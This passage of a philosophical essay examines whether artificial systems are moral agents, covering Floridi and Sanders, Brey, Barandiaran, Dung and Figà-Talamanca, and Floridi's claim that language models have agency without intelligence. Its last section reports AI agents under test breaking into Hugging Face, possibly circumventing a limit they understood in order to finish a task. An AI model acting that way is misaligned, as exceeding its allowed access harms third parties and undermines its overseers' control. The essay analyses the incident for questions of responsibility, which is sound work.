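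This level is not contrived, because the owner of the kitchen knows the strip this way, just as the user of a mail filter knows the filter without its code. Wearing out is not learning, as Floridi and Sanders could object, but their definition requires only that a system's interactions can change its rules, and wear can change the strip's rules.

Floridi and Sanders could exclude wear by requiring the change to serve some goal, as Jørgensen and colleagues do for non-trivial agents. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that Floridi and Sanders leave goals out, although people typically design artificial systems for specific objectives. Floridi said that he could have added goals without changing his conclusion. Adding them would exclude the knife strip and keep both learning devices. But somebody would then have to say when a thing has a goal, which is difficult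 for the groups and institutions that he wanted to include.

### How little the second gate excludes

All four devices in the table can cause good or evil. The plain thermostat may keep a newborn baby warm, and the fixed-rule filter may hide a letter telling a student "you have won" a scholarship. The second gate therefore excluded none of them, and any device that failed did so at the first. Without the first gate, nearly everything would be a moral agent, including earthquakes and diseases.

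Floridi's own ethics makes the second gate almost redundant:

1. Every agent is interactive, so it can act on its surroundings.
2. In information ethics, everything in those surroundings is an informational object with a weak claim to exist and flourish.
3. An agent that can act on such objects can nearly always damage or improve at least one of them.
4. Therefore nearly every agent is a moral agent.

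If only people and animals matter morally, the criterion is slightly narrower, because it depends on what an agent *can* cause, not what it is likely to cause. A program that recommends music still qualifies, since it can improve or spoil someone's evening, and even Menace does once Floridi puts it inside a commercial game.

One remedy would be to require the possible harm or benefit to be serious and reasonably likely. A learning thermostat might then be a moral agent in Norway, where people can die in an unheated house, but not in Singapore. This would remove trivial cases, but the learning filter would still be in the same class as a murderer, because losing a job is a serious harm.

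### Is cheap membership harmless?

Floridi and Sanders can reply that it does not matter if the class of moral agents is large. Calling a thermostat a moral agent does not give it rights or make it blameworthy. People only identify it as the source of some good or evil and repair it if necessary.

The rejoinder is that a concept covering both mail filters and murderers explains nothing about either. A detective investigating a murder wants to know what the murderer wanted and planned, while an engineer investigating why a filter deleted a job offer wants to know which messages it learned from. Classifying both the murderer and the filter as moral agents helps with neither investigation.

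"Nothing" is an exaggeration, because the murderer and the filter can both act unprompted and change with experience. Their good conduct last year is therefore weaker evidence about next year than a fixed-rule filter's would be, which is a reason to keep watching them. But that reason follows from their being agents, and the word "moral" adds only that what they do matters to somebody. The rejoinder therefore damages the second gate much more than the first.

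The reply also conflicts with a benefit Floridi claims for his view, that people can stop looking for a responsible human being when the source of an evil is something else. If counting the knife strip as a moral agent lets people stop looking, then counting it isn't harmless, because they could overlook the person who hung it above the dog's bed.

Brey also argues more generally against stretching the concept. He judges concepts by how well they draw attention to important features of a thing without obscuring others. People can reason with, persuade or threaten a human moral agent, but they can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding or removing it. If both are moral agents, the term no longer marks this difference. A defender could keep the broad term and add "responsible" when talking about people. Brey answers that features dropped from a basic concept become less central to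 how people think. He offers no evidence for this, and biologists who class humans as animals do not seem to forget that humans can talk.

Brey aims this argument mainly at a more radical view than Floridi and Sanders', on which knives and bridges can also be moral agents. It is less effective against Floridi and Sanders, because a learning filter falls between a person and a speed bump. Its user can't reason with it but can teach it without taking it apart.

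### Moral factors

Brey would reserve the term "moral agent" for beings that can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to follow moral standards, and that are responsible for what they do. This definition excludes young children, animals and every device in the table.

His broader term, "moral factor", covers anything that affects moral conduct or its results, and he draws three distinctions among such factors. A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a moral principle and negative if it works against it. It is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect, and accidental otherwise. It is outcome-oriented if it contributes to a result, such as harm to a person, and behaviour-oriented if it influences what somebody does, as a warning light does when it gets a driver to wear a seat belt. Relative to safe driving:

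| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | a speed bump | oil that somebody pours on the road to cause crashes |
| **Accidental** | a pothole that makes drivers slow down | oil that leaks from a lorry |

The filter that deleted the job offer was an accidental negative factor, and so was the knife strip when it dropped the knife. The strip can also be a positive factor, because it keeps knives out of a toddler's reach. Human beings are moral factors too. Brey would count both the availability of a gun and the people who encouraged the killer among the moral factors in a murder.

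Brey therefore excludes far more things from moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do, but his class of moral factors is larger than their class of moral agents. It includes the pothole, which they would probably not count as a moral agent. This is less of a problem for him because calling something a factor claims less than calling it an agent. The three distinctions also help an investigator decide what to ask next, though none of them separates the learning filter from the fixed one.

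Brey also discusses the narrower class of intelligent machines that Floridi and Sanders had in mind. He finds it unsatisfactory to make them moral agents by dropping responsibility from the definition, since philosophers have long tied moral agency to responsibility. He would call a machine a "quasi-moral agent" if it can deliberate about right and wrong and people expect it to behave morally. Neither filter would qualify, because they don't deliberate.

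### Norms of the system's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose a much narrower test than Floridi and Sanders do for whether something is an agent at all. The test covers agency in general, not moral agency, and has three conditions. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interaction with those surroundings, which the paper calls interactional asymmetry. It must also regulate that interaction by norms of its own.

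| | Individual | Source of the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| a cell that water enters by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if this benefits the cell | no |
| a person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| a kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| a bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

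These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor isn't an agent with respect to the tremor, but is one when pouring a cup of tea.

To explain asymmetry, they compare somebody who dives off a cliff with somebody who falls off it. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance treat both alike. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

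d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during some interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

Unlike the first two equations, the third treats the system and the environment differently, because it makes a change in the conditions depend on the system's own state. By tensing her legs at the edge, the diver replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of falling.

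The other two conditions exclude the devices. A thermostat does not produce or maintain itself, and people decide what counts as part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that all agents must, because people who define themselves could draw a thermostat's boundary.

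The condition about norms is more persuasive. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, so its own survival makes one direction better for it than the other. The learning filter's standard comes from its maker and user, and nothing goes wrong for the filter when it loses a job offer. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) later expressed the general idea by saying that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. The plain thermostat only brings a room to an equilibrium that a person has chosen.

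These conditions exclude the knife strip and all four devices. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the same conditions in *Transforming Agency* to exclude large language models. But the conditions do not require an agent to be alive, and Tomczyk (2025) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can count groups, and people combined with machines, as autonomous agents. A company plausibly qualifies, since its departments depend on one another and it must earn money to survive.

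The account still depends on the modeller's choices, however. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a change in the conditions or as an ordinary interaction between variables. Floridi and Sanders have the same trouble telling a change of rule from a change of state.

Narrowing the conditions for agency also does little to keep out too many moral agents if Floridi and Sanders' principle for moral agency stays the same. The bacterium that causes cholera meets these narrower conditions, and it kills people. Under the principle, it would therefore be a moral agent, while a program that decides who gets a hospital bed would not.

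### A profile instead of a verdict

Narrow definitions can also exclude too much. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the traditional philosophical thresholds for agency exclude most animals as well as artificial systems. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single threshold by describing each system on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the pursuit of certain states in varied circumstances and despite disturbances.
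- Autonomy is the ability to act without somebody's deliberate intervention, and increases with learning.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human intermediary.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later.
- Intentionality, in his sense, is the ability to act for reasons.

Any agency requires at least minimal goal-directedness. Dung follows Dennett in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A table has no goals because it does not move. A pocket calculator has none either, because saying that it wants the right answer does not help anyone predict what it will do. All living things have goals in this sense, and so do chess engines.

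Applied to the four devices, his definitions give roughly these profiles:

| | Goals | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain thermostat | minimal | minimal | high | none | none |
| learning thermostat | minimal | moderate | high | none | none |
| fixed-rule filter | none | none | none | none | none |
| learning filter | minimal | moderate | low | none | none |

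The plain thermostat is a borderline case. It keeps a room at 18 degrees even when somebody opens a window, but a mechanical explanation predicts this just as well. If it qualifies, this account admits something that Floridi and Sanders exclude. The knife strip does not qualify because it has no goal.

Write *a*₁ to *a*₅ for one system's scores and *b*₁ to *b*₅ for another's. The first has more agency overall if

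*a*ₙ ≥ *b*ₙ on all five dimensions, and *a*ₙ > *b*ₙ on at least one

The learning thermostat therefore has more agency than the plain one. Neither the plain thermostat nor the learning filter has more agency than the other, because only the thermostat acts directly on the physical world and only the filter learns.

This answers much of the complaint about filters and murderers. The two are no longer lumped together, since a murderer who plans a killing and reflects on the reasons for it scores far higher than the filter on planning and intentionality. Dung argues that a definition which only sorts things into agents and non-agents is uninformative if it counts only humans as agents, or if it counts nearly every animal and AI system as one.

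A profile doesn't settle who is a moral agent, though. Dung leaves that question aside, treating moral agency as a special kind of agency that involves acting on moral reasons. Someone still has to decide which scores matter for which purpose. For example, a landlord deciding how often to check the heating in an empty flat should look at autonomy and efficacy, and may worry more about the learning thermostat than the plain one. But a tenant who wants to know why the flat was freezing needs someone who can give reasons, which none of the thermostats in the table can do.

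## Large language models as agency without intelligence

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that large language models understand nothing of what they write. These programs have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A chatbot that runs on one can give a tenant several plausible reasons, in fluent English, why an empty flat froze in January. Floridi took the success of such programs to show that people have separated the ability to act from the need to be intelligent.

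### Acting without understanding

According to Floridi, language models do statistically what people do by grasping meaning. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise Dante's *Divine Comedy* in 50 words, it exceeded the limit and called the poem an epic, which scholars might dispute. He still thought the summary better than a mediocre student's. But when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, who has to be Laura, it gave an answer he called "kindly idiotic".

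Some critics had compared language models to parrots that repeat text without understanding it. Floridi finds the comparison only partly helpful, because the models rework their material into new texts and parrots have an intelligence of their own. He prefers to compare the models to a street trickster in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, who stuffs loose fibre into his mouth and pulls out an endless ribbon.

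Although writing a summary is not obviously an action, Floridi speaks of agency partly because OpenAI had improved ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behaviour in response to rewards. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to improve its effects. Floridi says that until now people had met this kind of agency only in nature, as in animals, or in the gods and spirits they believed in.

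### What the claim adds to the argument of 2004

In 2023 Floridi cites his 2004 article with Sanders and keeps its central idea, that an agent does not need a mind. He and Sanders had offered that idea so that ethics could proceed while others debated whether artificial agents have minds. Floridi now takes a side in that debate by claiming that language models have agency without intelligence, which is a riskier claim. If a language model turned out to understand what it wrote, it could still be an agent by the 2004 article's standards, but it would not be an example of agency without intelligence.

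The claim would also not be new if it meant only that some agents are not intelligent. The mail filter learns from its user, and Menace, made of matchboxes and beads, learned noughts and crosses in 1961. Language models differ from these mainly in their range, since the same program can summarise Dante, draft a contract and write software. But a wider range makes it less obvious that a program manages without intelligence, so Floridi has to explain how language models do so.

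His explanation is that people adapt the world to their machines, which he calls enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on one of his books, illustrates this with a dishwasher. The machine gets plates clean without washing them as a person does, because engineers have enclosed them in a box that suits it. Floridi expects artificial intelligence to succeed when people turn tasks that demand skill, such as ironing a shirt, into tasks that demand a lot of computation. It does best in settings like chess, where the rules define every legal move, rather than football, where they only forbid some of the things that players might do with the ball.

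Floridi now thinks "artificial agency" would be a better name than "artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture he gave at Ohio State University, describes systems that solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". In 2004, Floridi and Sanders treated intentions as relevant only to questions of responsibility, and Floridi now says that the systems have no intentions.

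In a 2025 article, Floridi also defended what he calls the multiple realisability of agency, the idea that very different things can be agents, just as coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's records can all be money. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) cites that article for the hypothesis that language models are a new kind of stochastic agent, meaning one whose behaviour depends partly on chance.

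Multiple realisability supports Floridi's claim that language models have agency better than it supports his claim that they lack intelligence. Philosophers of mind have long used the same idea to argue that minds could exist in things other than brains. If agency can take a new form in a language model, intelligence might too, so Floridi needs a separate argument that it does not.

### One model at four levels

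Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for treating them as agents, but assume that artificial agency is possible without asking whether it is. Wong names Floridi's editorial as an example. The complaint is fair to the editorial, where Floridi never applies the three tests of 2004 to ChatGPT. It would be less fair to his article with Sanders, where they at least say what a system must do to pass. Wong could still object that passing those tests does not amount to acting. Whether a language model passes them at all depends on the level of abstraction, much as it did for Menace.

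Suppose first that an observer records one question and the finished reply. The model is interactive, since it takes in text and sends text back. It is not autonomous, because it replies only when somebody asks. It is not adaptable either, because a single reply gives no evidence that the model's way of replying has changed.

A conversation can provide that evidence. Suppose a user asks for the "blick" of 10, and the model replies that it does not know the word. The user says that the blick of 3 is 7 and the blick of 5 is 11, then asks again. The model answers 21, which fits the rule of doubling a number and adding one. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text.

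Let *x* be the user's latest message, *h* everything earlier in the conversation, *y* the reply and *w* the weights. An observer who treats only *x* as the input finds that the rule has changed, because the probability of answering 21 to the same question has gone from almost nothing to almost one. At this level the model is adaptable. But what the model computes each time is

P(*y* | *h*, *x*; *w*)

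with the same *w*. If the observer counts *h* as part of the model's state, one fixed rule covers the whole conversation, and the model is no longer adaptable.

The verdict on Menace changed when somebody opened the boxes. A language model's user may have nothing to open, because the earlier messages are already on her screen. Whether the model adapts therefore depends less on what she can see than on whether she treats the transcript as the model's present state or as the experience that changed it. Either choice is reasonable. The model resembles a man with severe amnesia who rereads the whole conversation before each answer. One could say that he has learned what a blick is, since he can apply the word to numbers nobody mentioned, or that he has to work it out again every time.

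Even if the model learns, it isn't autonomous, because it does nothing between messages. It passes only the looser test that Floridi seemed to apply to Menace, in which choosing a move at random is a sign of autonomy. This is awkward for Floridi, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 also did nothing between messages.

Floridi might answer that the relevant learning happened in training, when rewards did change the weights. But engineers collected the feedback, ran the training and chose which version to release. If the engineers are outside the system, the weights changed in response to their actions, which shows adaptability but not autonomy. If they are part of the system, the agent is more like a company than a program.

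Suppose somebody builds the model into an assistant that manages Priya's diary. A timer starts it at six every morning. It reads her email, arranges meetings and saves notes for itself in a file. After she cancels an eight o'clock meeting, it notes that she dislikes early starts, and the next week it proposes ten o'clock instead. An observer who sees the emails and the diary but not the notes will find that the assistant is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and so an agent.

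The whole assistant passes here, including the timer and the notes, and not just the language model inside it. The same model may be working for thousands of other people without having learned anything about Priya. If she deletes the file, the assistant will go back to proposing eight. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* likewise requires an agent to be more than a model. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on the history it can access, its adaptive repertoire of responses, and its surroundings. The paper suggests that one could perhaps build such an agent by combining an architecture for simulated characters that store memories with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that uses language models to plan chemistry experiments.

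Finally, suppose an engineer can see the weights, the code and the notes. If *c*ₜ is what the assistant receives at time *t* and *m*ₜ the contents of its notes, then

*y*ₜ is drawn from P(*y* | *c*ₜ, *m*ₜ; *w*)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*m*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

where *G* is the procedure for updating the notes. Nothing in these two rules ever changes, so the assistant is not adaptable. If the company also retrained the model every night, the engineer could add *w* to the state and reach the same verdict.

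| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one reply | yes | no | no | no |
| a conversation, with earlier messages not counted as state | yes | no | yes | no |
| an assistant whose stored notes are out of sight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the assistant with its weights, code and notes in view | yes | yes | no | no |

Language models also show that seeing a mechanism is different from understanding it. Anyone who opens Menace's boxes can see that it tends to play a corner because the corner's beads have multiplied. An engineer with a language model's billions of weights can calculate the next word by running the model, but can learn very little from the numbers alone. So if publishing a program's code can take away its agency, as Floridi's remarks about hidden code imply, publishing a model's weights would take away the model's agency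 even though nearly everybody would be as puzzled by the model as before.

### The octopus's arm

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, grants that artificial systems can pass the three tests but denies that this makes them agents. His counterexample is an octopus's arm. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself, not the brain, settles where to bend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

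1. An octopus's arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
2. People can make sense of its movements as actions, such as fetching, only by referring to the whole octopus.
3. So the arm is not an agent.
4. People can likewise make sense of what an AI system does as an action only by referring to those who use it.
5. So AI systems are not agents either.

The first step's claim that the arm is adaptable is doubtful. The arm stores movement patterns that it probably acquired through experience, but Figà-Talamanca reports that the octopus's central brain remembers what the arm has touched. An observer who watched a severed arm for three hours might never see its rules change. Floridi could also accept that the arm is an agent at some level, just as he accepts that a company is an agent even though the people in it are agents too.

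The second step shows only that it can be hard to say what the arm is doing. A severed arm that curls around a crab might be fetching it or just inspecting it. An onlooker may likewise not know whether a stranger running down a street is exercising or late for a train, but the stranger is an agent either way. Figà-Talamanca anticipates a similar objection about sailors, whose tasks make full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He replies that each sailor's behaviour still makes sense as intentional on its own, whereas an AI system's does not.

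His argument that the arm lacks functional unity is more convincing. Functional unity requires a thing both to generate its own goals and to pursue them. The octopus's brain can arguably do the first and its arm the second, so only the whole animal is an agent. Like the arm, Priya's assistant pursues goals it did not generate, and it has no goal of its own that depends on her having meetings.

Figà-Talamanca proposes that AI systems are "responsive and contested scaffolds" rather than agents. A scaffold is a part of the environment that people use to help them think or act, such as pen and paper for doing sums. It is responsive if its behaviour changes with the information it receives, and contested if people cannot easily say whose action it supports. A social media recommendation system, for instance, helps users find things to read and helps the company learn about its users. Barandiaran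 and Almendros reach a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, which they call a library that talks. In their view, it has no purposes but can take part in tasks shaped by people's purposes.

"Scaffold" is a good description of a chatbot that helps a student with an essay, and it raises the useful question of whose essay it is. It fits less well when a system does something that neither its users nor its makers wanted, because the system is then not supporting any human action. Figà-Talamanca does not rule out future artificial agents. He thinks a more general AI could have functional unity, and that several AI systems working together could have it too, perhaps sooner. The group, rather than any of its members, would then be the agent.

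### Proving theorems without intelligence

Other critics focus their objections on the word "intelligence". *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* nearly reverses Floridi's position. It rejects the claim that the models lack intelligence but doubts that they are agents, because things should be able to be "up to" an agent. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) presents agency as central to the development of intelligence, in machines as well as in nature. If so, a system that learns by acting may become intelligent in the process, and the reinforcement learning that Floridi mentions would be a reason to expect agency and intelligence to occur together again.

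Part of this dispute is about words. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI systems uncontroversially have some intelligence if it is just the capacity for complex behaviour, but that this is much more controversial if intelligence entails genuine understanding, and perhaps conscious thought. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, makes a similar point about solving problems, which even plants can do. Floridi clearly means understanding, so the question is what evidence could show that a system understands something.

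Mathematics offers two remarkable cases from 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so one might credit some of the understanding to the mathematician. A human can't be credited in this way for the core of an October result. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm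 for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of the company's models found the core of a new method for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, with no human input. The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no method could be so fast.

Do such results count against Floridi? In his editorial he used failures as evidence, including the question about Laura and the models' trouble with simple logic and arithmetic. If failures support the claim that a model does not understand, successes have to count against it. Let *N* be the claim that the model does not understand, and *F* the event that it fails a given test. Then

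P(*N*) = P(*F*) P(*N* | *F*) + P(not *F*) P(*N* | not *F*)

The probability of *N* before the test is an average of its probabilities after a failure and after a success, so if a failure would raise it, a success must lower it. For example, suppose somebody is 80 percent sure that a model does not understand arithmetic, and thinks it is equally likely to pass or fail a test. If a failure would make her 90 percent sure, a success should leave her only 70 percent sure. Floridi can say that a particular success is weak evidence, but not that only the failures count.

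Floridi's idea of enveloping gives him a reason to call this success weak evidence. Lean makes mathematics something like chess, because its rules determine whether each step is legal. He had already predicted that AI would become the best player on the planet at any activity people could turn into a game with such rules. On this view, proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require understanding, just as winning at chess doesn't.

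This reply is good, and so was the prediction. But Lean's rules only determine which steps are valid, and very few valid steps lead to a proof. A program still has to find those steps, and when a person can do that, people normally say that she understands the problem. Enveloping explains how a program can check that it has succeeded, but it does not explain how the program finds a proof or show that it does so without intelligence.

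### Could anything count as understanding?

Floridi and colleagues offer a defence that does not depend on how well the models perform. They start with a person in some situation *h*, such as wanting to know what plants need for photosynthesis. P_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that people would read into a language model's output. The output is sound if

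P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

A model that names light and carbon dioxide gives a sound answer, although it omits water. If the model adds soil, it hallucinates. A refusal to answer is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was sound only if P_human(*h*) includes everything an ideal reader could deduce, because no earlier text contained the proof. That is a natural way to read the definition. But the model's achievement is then hard to dismiss as drawing on what people had already written, because a mathematician who proves a new theorem from known results does the same.

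Floridi and colleagues base their main argument on the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to mean something to the system that uses them. People connect the word "snow" to snow by seeing and touching it, and by holding one another accountable for what they say about it. In the diagram Floridi and colleagues use, an arrow for experience leads directly from people to the world, and the language model has no such arrow. The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that Paris is the capital. Other philosophers locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, and language models clearly have such relations, which are systematic. Floridi and colleagues reply that these are only shadows of human ones, which rest on experience and social practice.

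Floridi and colleagues say that the diagram formally shows the lack of grounding, but they assumed that lack when they drew it. Their argument therefore depends on their reasons for leaving the arrow out, which are better for snow than for prime numbers. Nobody has seen or touched the infinitely many numbers that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Mathematicians understand the hypothesis through definitions, proofs and one another's corrections, and a model that works with the proof assistant Lean has access to much of this. Floridi and colleagues hold that abstract thought in people requires an embodied foundation. That may be true of how people come to understand mathematics, but it does not follow that this is the only way to understand it.

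Adding cameras or a robot body would not satisfy them either, because the system would still be processing digital representations. But the human brain also works from signals, sent by the eyes and skin, so processing representations cannot rule out understanding. Their argument then depends on the claim that people have experiences and the machines do not. They leave open whether a machine with much richer senses and movement could ground its symbols.

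| What "intelligence" means | What would count against "without intelligence" | Where the claim stands after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the ability to do what people need intelligence for | success at such tasks | false |
| a grasp of reasons that carries over to new problems | success at problems whose answers nobody had written down | much weaker, at least for mathematics |
| understanding that rests on lived experience | evidence that the system has experiences | unaffected |

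Floridi can keep his claim by limiting it to the last row, but it then becomes a claim about experience. Semler would reply that a being could understand moral reasons without being conscious. Limiting the claim would also make the slogan less useful to engineers and regulators, who might take "without intelligence" to mean that a system cannot find a clever way around its restrictions.

### Who answers for the break-in at Hugging Face?

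In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and described how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

At a level of abstraction that records what the agents did but not their weights, the agents very probably pass Floridi and Sanders' three tests. They were also a source of harm, so they are accountable in the sense Floridi and Sanders gave the term in 2004, and OpenAI can stop or retrain them before anyone decides who deserves blame. California's suit is about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, and the agents can be the source of the attack even if OpenAI is at fault.

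But stopping the agents that took part would do little if the company could start more from the same model the next day. The lasting remedies are retraining the model and changing how the company tests it, and both are decisions for people.

As with HAL, choosing a remedy requires some idea of what the agents were trying to do. Clearer instructions may be enough for agents that misread a limit, but not for agents that understood it and got around it to finish a task. METR's investigators therefore had good reason to examine the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. Floridi could call talk of what the agents were trying to do a convenient way of describing programs that have no intentions, but the investigators would still need it to predict what similar agents might do next.

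*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) argues that a profile of a system's agency, like Dung's, can show how much autonomy the system has or how complex its goals are, but not what type of agency it has. The paper illustrates this with security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. "Agency without intelligence" names a type, but only by what is missing, so it would apply equally to agents that misread a limit and agents that evaded one.

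The case is also hard for Figà-Talamanca, who explains what AI systems do by the purposes of the people who use them. OpenAI wanted to test its agents, not to break into another company's platform. Figà-Talamanca could say that the agents together had something like functional unity, which he thinks groups of AI systems might achieve, but then he would have to accept that the group was an agent. He could instead say that the goal still came from the people who set the test, even though the means did not. The agents would then still be a scaffold, but one that harmed somebody who had never chosen to use it.

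In his editorial, Floridi expects some people to become "shepherds of AI systems", which is a better image for the company's position. A shepherd does not decide where each sheep goes, and nobody blames a sheep for eating a neighbour's crops. But the neighbour can fairly ask the shepherd why the gate was open, particularly if the sheep had strayed before. California's allegation is similar, since it depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen and what it did to prevent it.

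Floridi's later position on responsibility conflicts with his earlier one. In 2004 he and Sanders allowed that an artificial agent could do evil for which no human being was responsible. In 2025 he and his colleagues wrote that responsibility for a language model's output lies entirely with the people who design, operate and use it. Suppose a court found that OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the attack. There might be nobody to blame under the 2004 view. To defend the 2025 view, Floridi would need to explain why somebody at the company or among its users was still responsible.
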